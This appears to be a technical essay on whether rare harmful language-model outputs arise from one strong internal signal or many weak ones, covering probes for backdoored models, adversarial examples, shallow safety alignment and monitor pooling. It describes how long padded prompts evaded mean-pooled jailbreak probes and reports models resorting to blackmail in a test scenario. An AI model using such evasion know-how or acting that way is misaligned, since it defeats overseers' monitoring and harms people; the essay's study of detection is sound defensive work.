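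A linear probe scores an activation vector by projecting it onto a fixed direction. The researchers used the difference between the activations for two texts as the direction. In both texts, an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, and it answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text contained the trigger or any vulnerable code. The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a random prompt that set off the backdoor scored higher than a random harmless one 99.3% of the time. The same method found nothing in a model without a backdoor.

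The backdoor was easy to find in other ways too. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. In the middle layers, the direction along which activations for coding questions varied most was close to the one that separated triggering prompts from harmless ones. Anthropic warned that the way its researchers inserted the backdoor may have made the signal so prominent. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that simple probes may be enough here because these models are too simple.

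### Why a search for one direction tends to succeed

A single direction can predict a harmful output, or prevent it when erased, even if the activation along that direction is the sum of many weak contributions. The last layer always has such a direction, because the margin of output *t* over a fixed rival *r* is h · (wₜ − wᵣ). Erasing the direction wₜ − wᵣ from *h* reduces the margin to zero, whether one feature or a thousand produced it.

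Taking the difference between two averages can also make many small shifts look like one strong feature. Suppose an activation vector has 1,000 independent normal coordinates with standard deviation 1, and each is higher by 0.1 on average when a harmful output is coming. A probe that reads one coordinate would rank a harmful case above an ordinary one only 53% of the time. But the difference between the two average vectors has length 0.1 × √1,000 = 3.2, and a probe along that direction would rank the cases correctly about 99% of the time.

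Anthropic's probe probably did not work this way. In this example, a direction estimated from one independent harmful case and one ordinary case would be mostly noise, and the probe would be right only about 56% of the time. Anthropic's probe needed only two texts, and some random directions also did well, which suggests that the trigger shifted the activations by a very large amount. We can't tell from this how many features made up that shift.

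Steering can show that a feature is able to cause an output, but not that it usually does. In the example with 100 normal terms, setting any one term to 75 would push the total above 50 more than 99% of the time. But when the total exceeds 50 without intervention, the largest term averages about 3. Researchers choose the steering strength by its effect on the output, not by how often the feature reaches that strength on its own.

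Vetter and colleagues found that how much a feature changed during fine-tuning did not predict how much misalignment it caused when steered. The features that best produced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently remove it from the fine-tuned versions of those models.

Emergent misalignment also differs from a rare failure because fine-tuning changes the distribution of the contributions until harmful answers are common. Exponential tilting similarly makes a rare total typical, but it is the least improbable change that does so, while fine-tuning produces whatever change best fits its training examples. The features that fine-tuning strengthens may therefore differ from those behind a once-in-a-billion failure of the original model.

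### Many small changes to the input

Adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them, provide the best evidence for many weak contributions. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained them using a score that is a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker adds a change η to the input *x*, the score becomes

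w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

Suppose that the attacker may change each input coordinate by at most ε. The best choice is to raise every coordinate that has a positive weight by ε and lower every coordinate that has a negative weight by ε. Each coordinate then adds ε times the absolute value of its weight, so the score rises by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where *m* is the average absolute weight and *n* the number of coordinates. The limit on each change stays the same as *n* grows, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to *n*. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels. If every weight is 0.1 in absolute value and ε is 0.25, each pixel adds only 0.025, but together they add 19.6.

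This can explain failures in a neural network only if the network's score behaves roughly like a weighted sum near each input. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks do behave this way, because their designers chose nearly linear components that are easy to train. They tested this by replacing *w* with the gradient, which measures how the network's training loss responds to a small change in each pixel, and moving every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images and a deeper network 89.4%. The deeper network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

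The success of this attack does not prove that networks are linear over the whole distance. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of linear pieces and found that an image and its adversarial version usually lie on different pieces, so one set of weights usually does not apply all the way. The path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction does.

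The change in the score is still a sum over pixels. Each pixel contributes its own change multiplied by its average gradient along the path. But the gradient at the starting point fails to predict this average.

### Interference between superposed features

The linear argument explains why many small changes can add up, but not why a network would be sensitive to changes that mean nothing to a person. Superposition is a possible reason, because interference from many features can add up in the reading of one. Suppose 200 other features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05 in absolute value, and an attacker activates each by 0.1, choosing signs that raise the target's reading. Each adds only 0.005, but together they raise the reading by 1. With random signs, the reading would typically change by about 0.07.

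*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first connected superposition to adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, vulnerability to adversarial attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The paper left open how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions, using small networks trained to pass 100 features through 20 hidden units. Making the features sparser generally increased both superposition and vulnerability. They also trained networks on adversarial examples to make them more robust, and this reduced superposition. In the pair of networks they compared closely, the average interference between features was about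 half as large in the robust one.

The evidence from a realistic network is weaker because the researchers could not control superposition directly there. In the image classifier ResNet18, a strong attack raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128. The large increase would be expected if the strong attack worked through many features at once, but an autoencoder might also use more features because it had never seen such images.

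Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the attacks themselves. In a linear network, an attack of fixed length raises one class's score most, relative to another's, when it changes each input in proportion to

vᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ)

where *vᵢ* is the direction the network gives to input *i*, and *wₖ* and *wⱼ* are the directions from which it reads the scores of the target class and the original class. An input that belongs to neither class still matters if its direction overlaps with the difference. The team trained networks with fewer hidden dimensions than classes and then searched for attacks by computer. The attacks closely matched the prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When there were as many dimensions as classes, so that the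 classes didn't need to overlap, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

Vision transformers trained on photographs showed the same pattern less cleanly. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last layer before classification and measured how well the overlaps between classes predicted the attack's effect on classes other than the two involved. With ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when that layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but may not be necessary. They also see their account as refining Goodfellow's. Near-linearity makes attacks easy to find, they argue, and the overlaps determine which directions are vulnerable.

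*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that making a network more robust does not always reduce superposition, as it should if superposition were the whole explanation. The paper measured superposition with an entropy-based count of features like the one described earlier. Training on adversarial examples reduced the count by up to 60% in networks that learned to distinguish ten classes. In networks with only two classes, it as much as doubled the count, although the networks became more robust. In a full-width ResNet-18, the count fell in early layers and rose in deep ones.

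### Chosen inputs and random inputs

An attacker picks the changes that raise the score, whereas ordinary inputs vary for reasons unrelated to it. In the example with 784 pixels, suppose each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.25 at random. The score then changes by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.025 × √784 = 0.7. The attacker's change of 19.6 is 28 standard deviations from that average. Random changes would produce it only if all 784 raised the score, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³⁶. The probability of reaching even half the attacker's change is below 10⁻⁴⁴.

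Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network trained on images with random noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial images, while one trained on adversarial images misclassified 17.9%.

Adversarial examples are still relevant to rare failures. If the score is a weighted sum and the inputs vary like independent normal noise with equal variance, the tilted distribution for a very high score shifts the mean of each input in proportion to its weight. The strongest attack of a given length shifts the inputs in the same direction. In this special case, an attack shows that the most likely rare failure is a small shift in almost every input, but it doesn't show how often such a failure happens.

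Neighbouring pixels in real images tend to be similar, and the words of a sentence depend on one another. These correlations can make a shared shift far more likely than it would be under independent noise, as the earlier example with a common factor showed, or can rule out the particular pattern that an attack needs. Many weak contributions can explain a natural failure only if inputs that occur in practice sometimes push them in the same direction. The experiments on adversarial examples do not test this, because the attacker chooses inputs that align the contributions. Most of these experiments also concern images, whose pixels can change by tiny amounts, whereas text can change only by whole tokens.

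### The removal test

An experiment could distinguish one strong feature from many weak contributions. A researcher would collect ordinary inputs and inputs on which the harmful output occurred without anyone provoking it, then split the margin on each into contributions. She would replace the largest contribution with its average value on ordinary inputs, record the remaining margin, and repeat with the next largest until all have been replaced. Setting contributions to zero instead could break the network, as happened with massive activations.

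The number of removals it takes for the margin to fall below zero can misrepresent how many terms contributed. In the example with 100 normal terms, the rare totals above the threshold of 50 average about 52, and the largest term averages about 3. Removing that term therefore usually brings the total back below the threshold, even though all 100 terms contributed.

A better measure is the gap between the curves for rare and ordinary inputs. In the normal example, the gap starts at 52 and shrinks by only about 0.5 with each removal, because every term in a rare set is about that much higher than its counterpart in an ordinary set. The gap is about 47 after ten removals and about 26 after 50. In the example with 100 Pareto terms and a threshold of 250, the gap typically falls from about 126 to about 4 after one removal. A steady decline indicates a conspiracy, and a sudden drop indicates a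 single big jump. A drop followed by a slow decline would indicate both, as when a rare feature fires and many small deviations supply the rest. The effective number of contributions is a single figure, so it would hide this pattern.

The closest published experiment is in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-3B separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. For each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's activations towards a misalignment direction. They then simultaneously replaced the outputs of the top five heads with those of the original model, and compared the effect with that of doing the same to five random heads from the same layers.

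| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, no heads replaced | Top five replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The five heads clearly matter more than five random ones, but considerable misalignment remains without them. The rates come from 144 answers to nine prompts, and a small change in the margin can also cause a steep drop in the rate.

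Haseeb and Tahir also measured a margin, the difference in average log-probability per token between a fixed misaligned answer and a fixed aligned one. Fine-tuning raised it by about 0.29 on ten test prompts in each of the three versions. Three heads were among the top five in every version, and replacing those three lowered the margin by 0.06 to 0.12 on nine other prompts. If the two sets of prompts are comparable, the three heads account for roughly 20% to 40% of the change. If all 368 heads contributed equally, three would account for less than 1%, so the contributions are highly concentrated, but they do not amount to a single jump.

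In a full removal test, the researcher would have to run the rest of the network again after each removal, because removing a contribution in an early layer changes what later layers compute. The test would also need more than one way of dividing the margin, because an autoencoder that splits one feature into ten would turn a sudden drop into a gradual decline. Editing the weights instead of the activations may not remove a contribution permanently. Nadaf tried three edits to finished models, and none removed the misalignment. In one case, about 97% of the structure he had deleted formed again.

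Finding inputs that produce harmful outputs is the hardest part. Haseeb and Tahir could use 144 answers because their models misbehaved in 39% to 51% of them. If an output occurs once in a billion queries, collecting a single curve for it would take about a billion queries.

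## Failures built up over many tokens

A harmful answer usually takes many steps, each with its own margin. At each step, the model draws a token from a distribution that depends on the prompt and on the tokens it has already drawn. The probability of a whole completion (the text the model adds to the prompt) is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

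log p(x₁, …, x_T) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Every probability here also depends on the prompt. Each contribution now comes from a token, and a completion's total probability may be low because of a few very improbable tokens or many slightly improbable ones. The theorems for independent terms do not apply directly, because each token changes the distribution of all the tokens after it.

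### Two completions a billion times less probable than usual

Suppose two 100-token completions are each a billion times less probable than a typical one. In the first, one token is a billion times less probable than usual and the other 99 are as probable as usual. In the second, 90 tokens are each about 21% less probable than usual, since 0.794⁹⁰ is about 10⁻⁹, and the other ten are as probable as usual. The first completion's natural log-probability is lower by 20.7 at one token, while the second's is lower by 0.23 at each of 90 tokens.

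The comparison with a typical completion matters because nearly every long completion is improbable. If a model gives each token in a 90-token reply a probability of 0.79, the reply has an absolute probability of about 10⁻⁹, even though each token was the most likely one at its step.

Ordinary sampling often produces completions like the second one. If the negative log-probabilities of the 100 tokens varied independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, their total would have a standard deviation of 10, and it would be at least 20.7 above average in about one completion in 50. The first completion is much harder to produce. Many systems sample only from the most probable tokens, such as those that together make up 90% of the probability, which rules out a token with probability 10⁻⁹.

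Harmful outputs are rare in a different sense, in that the combined probability of all harmful completions is small.

### Rare completions of a small story model

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, estimated such combined probabilities for TinyStories-8M, a model with a few million parameters trained on children's stories written by another language model. Every completion was 100 tokens long and continued the same prompt, which introduces a rhinoceros in a forest and stops partway through the word "rhinoceros".

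They recorded each completion's log-probability and its automated readability index, a standard measure of how hard a text is to read:

ARI = 4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

The readability index was calculated for the prompt and completion together. A score of 1 means the text suits a reader aged five or six, and a score of 14 means it suits a university student. A model trained on children's stories should almost never write at university level, so a high score served as an example of unwanted behaviour.

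Direct sampling gave about 4 million completions for each quantity, with few or none in the tails. To sample the tails, the team applied exponential tilting to whole completions. Drawing a tilted completion token by token is difficult because the tilting factor depends on the finished text, so they used transition path sampling, a method from statistical physics. It cuts an existing completion at a random position and lets the model rewrite everything after the cut. The method always keeps the new text if it is more extreme in the desired direction, and otherwise keeps it with a probability that falls exponentially with how much less extreme it is.

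Dorman and colleagues increased the tilt in ten stages in each direction. They discarded the first tenth of each stage and any stage in which parallel runs disagreed too much. They then reweighted the remaining samples, together with 200,000 direct ones, to recover the model's original probabilities. Reweighting and direct sampling each used about 400 million tokens per quantity, but reweighting reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower. Doubling the number of steps changed some estimates in the far tails by nearly their own size, so the researchers trust those estimates only to the order of magnitude.

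Both quantities had strongly non-Gaussian tails. Dorman and colleagues attribute this to correlations between successive tokens, which make extreme outcomes more likely, as in the earlier example of correlated normal terms. But a non-Gaussian tail is not enough to identify the regime, because either one decisive token or a shared influence on many tokens could produce it.

The team then examined the hardest-to-read completions. Among ordinary completions, higher-scoring ones tended to be slightly less probable. But some completions scored far above anything in the training data and still had high probabilities, and many of these were repetitive. One gives the rhinoceros a friend called "Trurururu" and then repeats the syllable "ru" dozens of times. A very long word raises the score because it adds characters without adding words, and each extra character per word adds 4.71 points.

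Dorman and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on repetition when it is far from its training data. Their sampler also often got stuck in repetitive text during strongly tilted runs, because almost any rewriting would have lowered the score.

### Falling into a loop

These completions were rare as a group, although each was likely under the model. One possible explanation is that an improbable early step leads into a loop, after which every step is ordinary. Dorman and colleagues did not test this inference. A test would require the probability of each token, and they analysed the totals.

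The arithmetic is at least plausible. Suppose the model enters the loop through one token with probability 10⁻⁷, and each of the next 60 tokens has a probability of 0.95. Together, these 61 tokens have a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, whereas 61 ordinary tokens with a probability of 0.4 each have a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁵. The looping text is then about 10¹⁶ times as probable as any one ordinary text, even though the model enters the loop only once in ten million attempts. Ranked by total log-probability, it would be among the model's most likely outputs, and the improbable step would be visible only in the token-by-token probabilities.

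Larger models also fall into loops. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied open reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The next-token probabilities looked fairly normal when a loop began, but the model became increasingly confident as it repeated itself. The team reproduced this in a small network trained to find paths through a graph. When one training example in 1,000 was an endless loop, the network behaved almost normally at first, but once it started looping, its probability of continuing the loop rose towards 1.

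This supports the idea that the steps after a model enters a loop are ordinary, but it doesn't show that entering the loop is improbable. The smallest model in one family looped in 76% of its answers at low temperature, a setting that makes a model pick its most likely token nearly every time. A loop can therefore begin with the model's most likely token. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) compared 50 looping and 50 normal samples and found unusually high uncertainty where loops began. If several tokens are about equally likely at that point, the model can enter a loop without choosing an improbable one.

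### Decisive tokens and gradual drift

Researchers have tested the question more directly on mathematical reasoning, where they can check whether a final answer is right. The simplest argument for even accumulation assumes that every token has the same small chance of being wrong. If this chance is 1% and errors are independent, only 37% of 100-token answers are entirely correct. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that errors matter only in a small minority of tokens, which it calls key tokens, and cites a measurement that they make up 9% of the tokens in natural text. If 9 of the 100 tokens are key and each has the same 1% chance of being wrong, 91% of answers would be correct.

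Errors at different steps are not independent. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on repetitive tasks of increasing length and found that the error rate per step grew with task length, because earlier steps affected later ones.

To find the tokens that matter, researchers stop a solution partway, let the model finish it many times, and count how often it reaches the right answer. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) used this method on failed solutions to find tokens after which no continuation succeeded. These often differed from the tokens that people had marked as mistakes, including in 56.7% of cases for calculation errors on one set of school problems.

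*Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for the tokens that trigger a failure, even if the model could still recover. The researchers generated 1,610 solutions with seven open models of up to 8 billion parameters, and sampled 64 continuations after nearly every token. A "cliff token" lowers the estimated chance of success by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for sampling noise, in practice at least 18 points.

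Of the solutions, 358 contained cliff tokens, 709 in total. On failed school problems with a cliff token, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 60% of new attempts that started just before the first cliff token and in 23% of those that started just after it. One token can therefore greatly lower the chance of success, but it rarely determines the outcome alone. Of the solutions with a cliff token, 47.2% had more than one, and 32.4% still reached the right answer.

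A decisive token can also be a likely one. Between 38% and 82% of cliff tokens, depending on the model, were the model's top choice. Qwen3-8B gave nearly half of them a probability close to 1. A search for unusually improbable tokens would miss these.

A solution whose chance of success falls gradually contains no cliff tokens, so this method is biased towards finding sudden drops. Ko and colleagues also compared the chance of success at points 32 tokens apart. About 38% of the stretches with a significant drop contained no cliff token. They treat these cases as false alarms, caused partly by minor drops that add up, but gradual accumulation would produce the same pattern. Sampling noise may explain some of them.

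Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, divided a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions to competition problems into segments. A stronger model judged each segment, and people checked its judgments. Over 85% of errors began in the first 30% of a solution, and 43.5% of failed solutions had exactly one invalid segment. Errors appear early partly because their position is measured relative to the solution's length, and failed solutions continue much longer after the error than correct ones do. An error in the tenth segment is halfway through a 20-segment solution but in the first 10% of a 100-segment one.

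Uncertainty rose sharply where these errors began. *EDIS* (2026) also found 1.7 to 3.6 times as many uncertainty spikes in wrong solutions as in correct ones. However, one typical pattern was a steady rise over many consecutive tokens, which fits gradual deterioration better than a sudden jump.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) describe the clearest case of gradual accumulation. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They then selected 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. For each chain, they copied the first few sentences into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue from there 100 times. As they copied more sentences, the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one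 sentence. The hint shifted many small decisions in the same direction. For example, the model wrote "Wait", a sign that it was reconsidering, 30% less often when it had seen the hint.

The same researchers studied a test scenario in which four models sometimes resorted to blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had the largest effect on the outcome, while sentences about self-preservation had almost none. But blackmail was far more common here than a one-in-a-billion failure, since the team could collect 20 cases from each model.

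*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) studied rarer outputs, toxic stories that a larger TinyStories model wrote about once in 80,000 attempts from one prompt. The method sorts unfinished stories into groups, generates extra continuations from the rarer groups, and corrects for the extra copies. It was less efficient than plain sampling when it sorted stories by the toxicity of the text so far, but up to about twice as efficient when it sorted the earliest fragments by the model's internal activations. The activations therefore seem to contain information about a toxic ending before the text does, which could reflect either an early decisive step or the start of a gradual drift.

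### Safety training and the first tokens of a reply

Safety training makes harmful replies less probable, and researchers can measure where in a reply it does so. The log of the ratio between a reply's probabilities after and before training is a sum with one term per token. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found that models with and without safety training differed mostly in the first few tokens, which it calls "shallow safety alignment". It also found that a model without safety training became about as safe as one with it when its replies were made more likely to start with a standard refusal.

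A harmful reply from a shallowly trained model therefore resembles the first of the two completions above. If an unusual input restores the one improbable step to its probability before training, the whole reply becomes as probable as it was then. If training had instead made 90 tokens each 21% less probable, restoring one of them would only raise the reply's probability, relative to its value before training, from 10⁻⁹ to 1.26 × 10⁻⁹.

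*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why training on complete refusals mainly changes the model's predictions of the first words. A token that the model already predicts with near certainty gives almost no training signal. Even before this training, a model that has read the first words of a refusal gives high probability to the rest.

Their proof assumes that the later tokens have probabilities close to 1. In the two Llama models they measured, these probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, which is too low for the proof's bound to rule anything out. They present the measurement as evidence for a softer version of the assumption. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive training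 signal from the whole reply, while late tokens receive much less.

Other training methods spread the change over more of the reply. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model first assesses the request and then commits to a decision. The effect of training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision token and fades afterwards. Replies became safer or less safe depending on how the decision was overwritten, so one step still decides much of the outcome. In *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, the difference from the untrained model stays high throughout replies to safety-related prompts and low in replies to general ones. But this does not prove that the model would resist a harmful continuation at each token, because a model that has learned to reason differently about safety-related prompts would also differ at every token.

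## Detecting one strong signal and detecting many weak ones

A monitor is a program that reads a model's inputs, outputs or activations and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. It usually has to combine thousands of readings, such as one per feature or token, into one decision. The best way to combine them depends on whether a failure raises one reading a lot or many readings a little.

### The largest reading and the sum

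Suppose a monitor takes 10,000 readings that are independent and standard normal on ordinary inputs. A maximum test raises an alarm if the largest reading exceeds a threshold. For *n* readings the usual threshold is √(2 ln n), here about 4.3, because the largest of *n* ordinary readings is seldom much higher than that. A sum test adds the readings and divides by √n, here 100, so that the result is also standard normal on ordinary inputs.

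If every reading rises by 0.05, the total rises by 500 and the standardised sum by 5, but the largest reading rises only from 3.85 to 3.90 on average. If one reading rises by 5 instead, it usually exceeds the maximum test's threshold, but the standardised sum rises by only 0.05. The table gives each test's chance of an alarm when both have the same false alarm rate.

| Test | Ordinary input | Every reading up by 0.05 | One reading up by 5 |
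|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 8.5% | 10.5% | 78% |
| Sum | 8.5% | 99.99% | 9.3% |

The best possible test uses the ratio of the readings' probabilities under the two explanations. For a conspiracy among light-tailed terms, that ratio depends only on the sum under exponential tilting, so no test beats one based on the sum. If one unknown reading has jumped by *a*, the ratio is the average of e^(a·xᵢ − a²/2) over all the readings xᵢ. When *a* is 5, the largest reading dominates that average, so the maximum test is close to the best.

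A monitor can run both tests with little loss of accuracy. If each test raises false alarms on about 4.4% of ordinary inputs, the combined rate is still 8.5%. Together they detect the small shift across all readings 99.95% of the time and the single jump 74% of the time.

The sum test requires knowing which way each reading should move. If half the readings rise by 0.05 and the others fall by 0.05, the changes cancel. The usual remedy is to add the squares of the readings, but this is much less sensitive. All 10,000 readings would have to move by about 0.27, over five times as far, to shift the sum of squares by five standard deviations.

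The sum of squares is also poor at finding a single jump. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) shows that this test needs a jump at least of order n^(1/4), which is 10 for 10,000 readings, whereas the maximum test needs only about √(2 ln n).

### Signals that are both rare and weak

Between these extremes, a failure may raise a few hundred readings out of a million, each by too little to stand out. The statistician Yuri Ingster worked out when such a signal is detectable. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, present his result using a model in which all *n* readings are standard normal on ordinary inputs. On inputs that cause the failure, a small fraction of the readings, n^(−s), have a mean of √(2r ln n) instead of zero. A larger *s* makes the affected readings rarer, and a larger *r* makes them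 stronger. With a million readings, s = 1/2 means that 1,000 are affected and s = 3/4 means that about 32 are.

The detection boundary is the strength *r* above which detection becomes possible:

ρ(s) = s − 1/2 for *s* between 1/2 and 3/4

ρ(s) = (1 − √(1 − s))² for *s* between 3/4 and 1

If *r* is above ρ(s), the best test's error rates tend to zero as *n* grows. If *r* is below ρ(s), no test does better than guessing.

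The maximum test achieves this boundary only when *s* is at least 3/4. For more common signals it needs strength (1 − √(1 − s))², which is 0.086 at *s* = 1/2, where the boundary is zero. The sum test fails for every *s* above 1/2, because the standardised sum moves by n^(1/2−s) √(2r ln n), which shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Below 1/2, the sum test succeeds even if the individual shifts shrink towards zero as *n* grows, as long as they do not shrink too fast.

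Higher criticism covers the whole range above 1/2 without knowing *r* or *s*. The name comes from John Tukey, who told of a young researcher pleased to have found 11 significant results at the 5% level among 250 tests. Chance alone would give 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring how far the number of significant results exceeds its expected value, in standard deviations, which here gives −0.4. Donoho and Jin compute this excess at every significance level up to a limit and take the largest value. If pᵢ is the *i*-th smallest p-value (the probability that an ordinary reading would be at least as high), the statistic is

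HC = max over i of √n (i/n − pᵢ) / √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

The best place to look for extra readings is at twice their mean, 2μ, provided that 2μ is below √(2 ln n). Few of the extra readings get that high, but ordinary readings become rare even faster. The number of extra readings above a level *t* falls roughly as e^(−(t−μ)²/2), and the random variation in the number of ordinary ones falls as e^(−t²/4), so the ratio of the first to the second is largest at t = 2μ.

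Donoho and Jin simulated a million readings, of which 1,000 had a mean μ of 2.04. About 23 ordinary readings exceed 2μ, and the shifted ones add about 21 more, an excess of over four standard deviations. At a false alarm rate of 7%, counting the readings above 2μ detects the signal about 98% of the time, compared with about 71% for the sum test and 51% for the maximum test. Higher criticism searches over all levels because μ is unknown, but in their simulation its values with and without the signal were still clearly separated.

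The theory can be too optimistic for realistic numbers of readings. When s = 1/2 and r = 0.05, detection is possible as the number of readings goes to infinity. But Donoho and Jin calculate that even with ten billion readings, the expected excess at the best level is below the value higher criticism typically takes on ordinary data.

Higher criticism is itself prone to single big jumps, because one tiny p-value can make it very large, and this gives it a heavy tail on ordinary data. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, often recommend ignoring p-values below 1/n. Ignoring them lowers the threshold for a 0.1% false alarm rate from about 30 to about 5.

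A monitor would also need accurate p-values, since *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) notes that higher criticism assumes a known distribution for ordinary readings. Assigning a feature's reading a p-value of 10⁻⁵ requires either observing more than 100,000 ordinary inputs or assuming the shape of the distribution's tail. Correlated readings are another problem. In a leukaemia dataset with 3,571 genes, Donoho and Jin found a p-value for the whole set of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ when they simulated normal scores, but about 0.01 when they shuffled the real measurements. A network's features are probably correlated too, since they share an input.

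Overlapping feature directions are less of an obstacle in theory. Reading features in superposition is similar to regression with far more variables than observations, and Arias-Castro and colleagues proved that the same boundary holds for such regression if most pairs of variables are only weakly correlated.

At least one paper has tried the method on a language model. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023) converts activations to p-values and uses higher criticism to search for the subset that departs most from normal data. Such a test may detect that some readings have shifted without identifying which ones, because, as Donoho and Jin describe, identification is possible only under a narrower range of conditions.

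### Pooling over tokens

In the monitors that developers use today, this choice mostly arises across tokens. A probe scores every token and then pools the scores into one number. Max pooling takes the highest score, mean pooling takes the average, and attention pooling takes a weighted average with learned weights.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when users ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and tested them on long ones. The ordinary long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, and the long attacks were harmful requests placed before, after or within large amounts of code.

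| How the probe pools tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum, after training with attention | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum, in training and use | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum over ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

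Averaging token scores dilutes a short attack in a long prompt. If 100 tokens each score 10 points higher than usual, the mean rises by 1 in a 1,000-token prompt but by only about 0.001 in a 900,000-token prompt. The threshold, which the developers set using short prompts, stays the same.

The maximum has the opposite weakness, since every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose an ordinary token exceeds the threshold with probability 1 in 100,000. If tokens are independent, a prompt of 1,000 tokens sets off a false alarm 1% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens 99.99% of the time. The actual false alarm rates were lower, but one probe reached 82% when it used 20 separate maxima instead of the default ten.

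Averaging scores over a short window and then taking the maximum works when the evidence spans several neighbouring tokens. If ten consecutive scores each rise by two standard deviations, the highest of them averages about 3.5 standard deviations above the ordinary mean, below the typical largest of 10,000 ordinary scores. The average of the ten, however, rises by more than six of its own standard deviations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), reports that smoothing scores over 16 tokens and weighting the training loss with a softmax each improved its probes, and that the two together worked best.

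Kramár and colleagues could also solve the problem by training an attention probe on long prompts, but this made training 22 times as expensive.

These tests concentrated the evidence by design. Detection was harder on the team's other dataset of conversations, in which harmful intent emerges over several turns. Every probe that missed fewer than 20% of those attacks raised false alarms on at least 24% of harmless conversations about security.

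Averaging can work better than taking the maximum when evidence is spread across a text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes to find conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. Attention, softmax-weighted and mean pooling worked best, and they suggest this is probably because the whole conversation often supplies the necessary context. Max pooling nearly matched them only on a set of medical texts, where specific words may have been enough to identify high-stakes cases. The best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false alarm rate.

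Max pooling again has the advantage in detecting false statements in long answers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that it had the highest average AUROC in all six of the paper's tests. For Mistral-Nemo, its lead over mean pooling grew from 8.1 points with answers of up to 256 tokens to 12.1 points with answers of up to 1,024, as you would expect from a localised error, since one invented date can make a long answer false.

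Learned weights can work less well than equal weights. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found attention pooling consistently worse than mean pooling when harmful examples were scarce in training, especially on long answers. When few examples contain the evidence, the probe gets little training in which parts of an answer to weight heavily. Balancing the two classes helped, but attention pooling still did worse on long answers.

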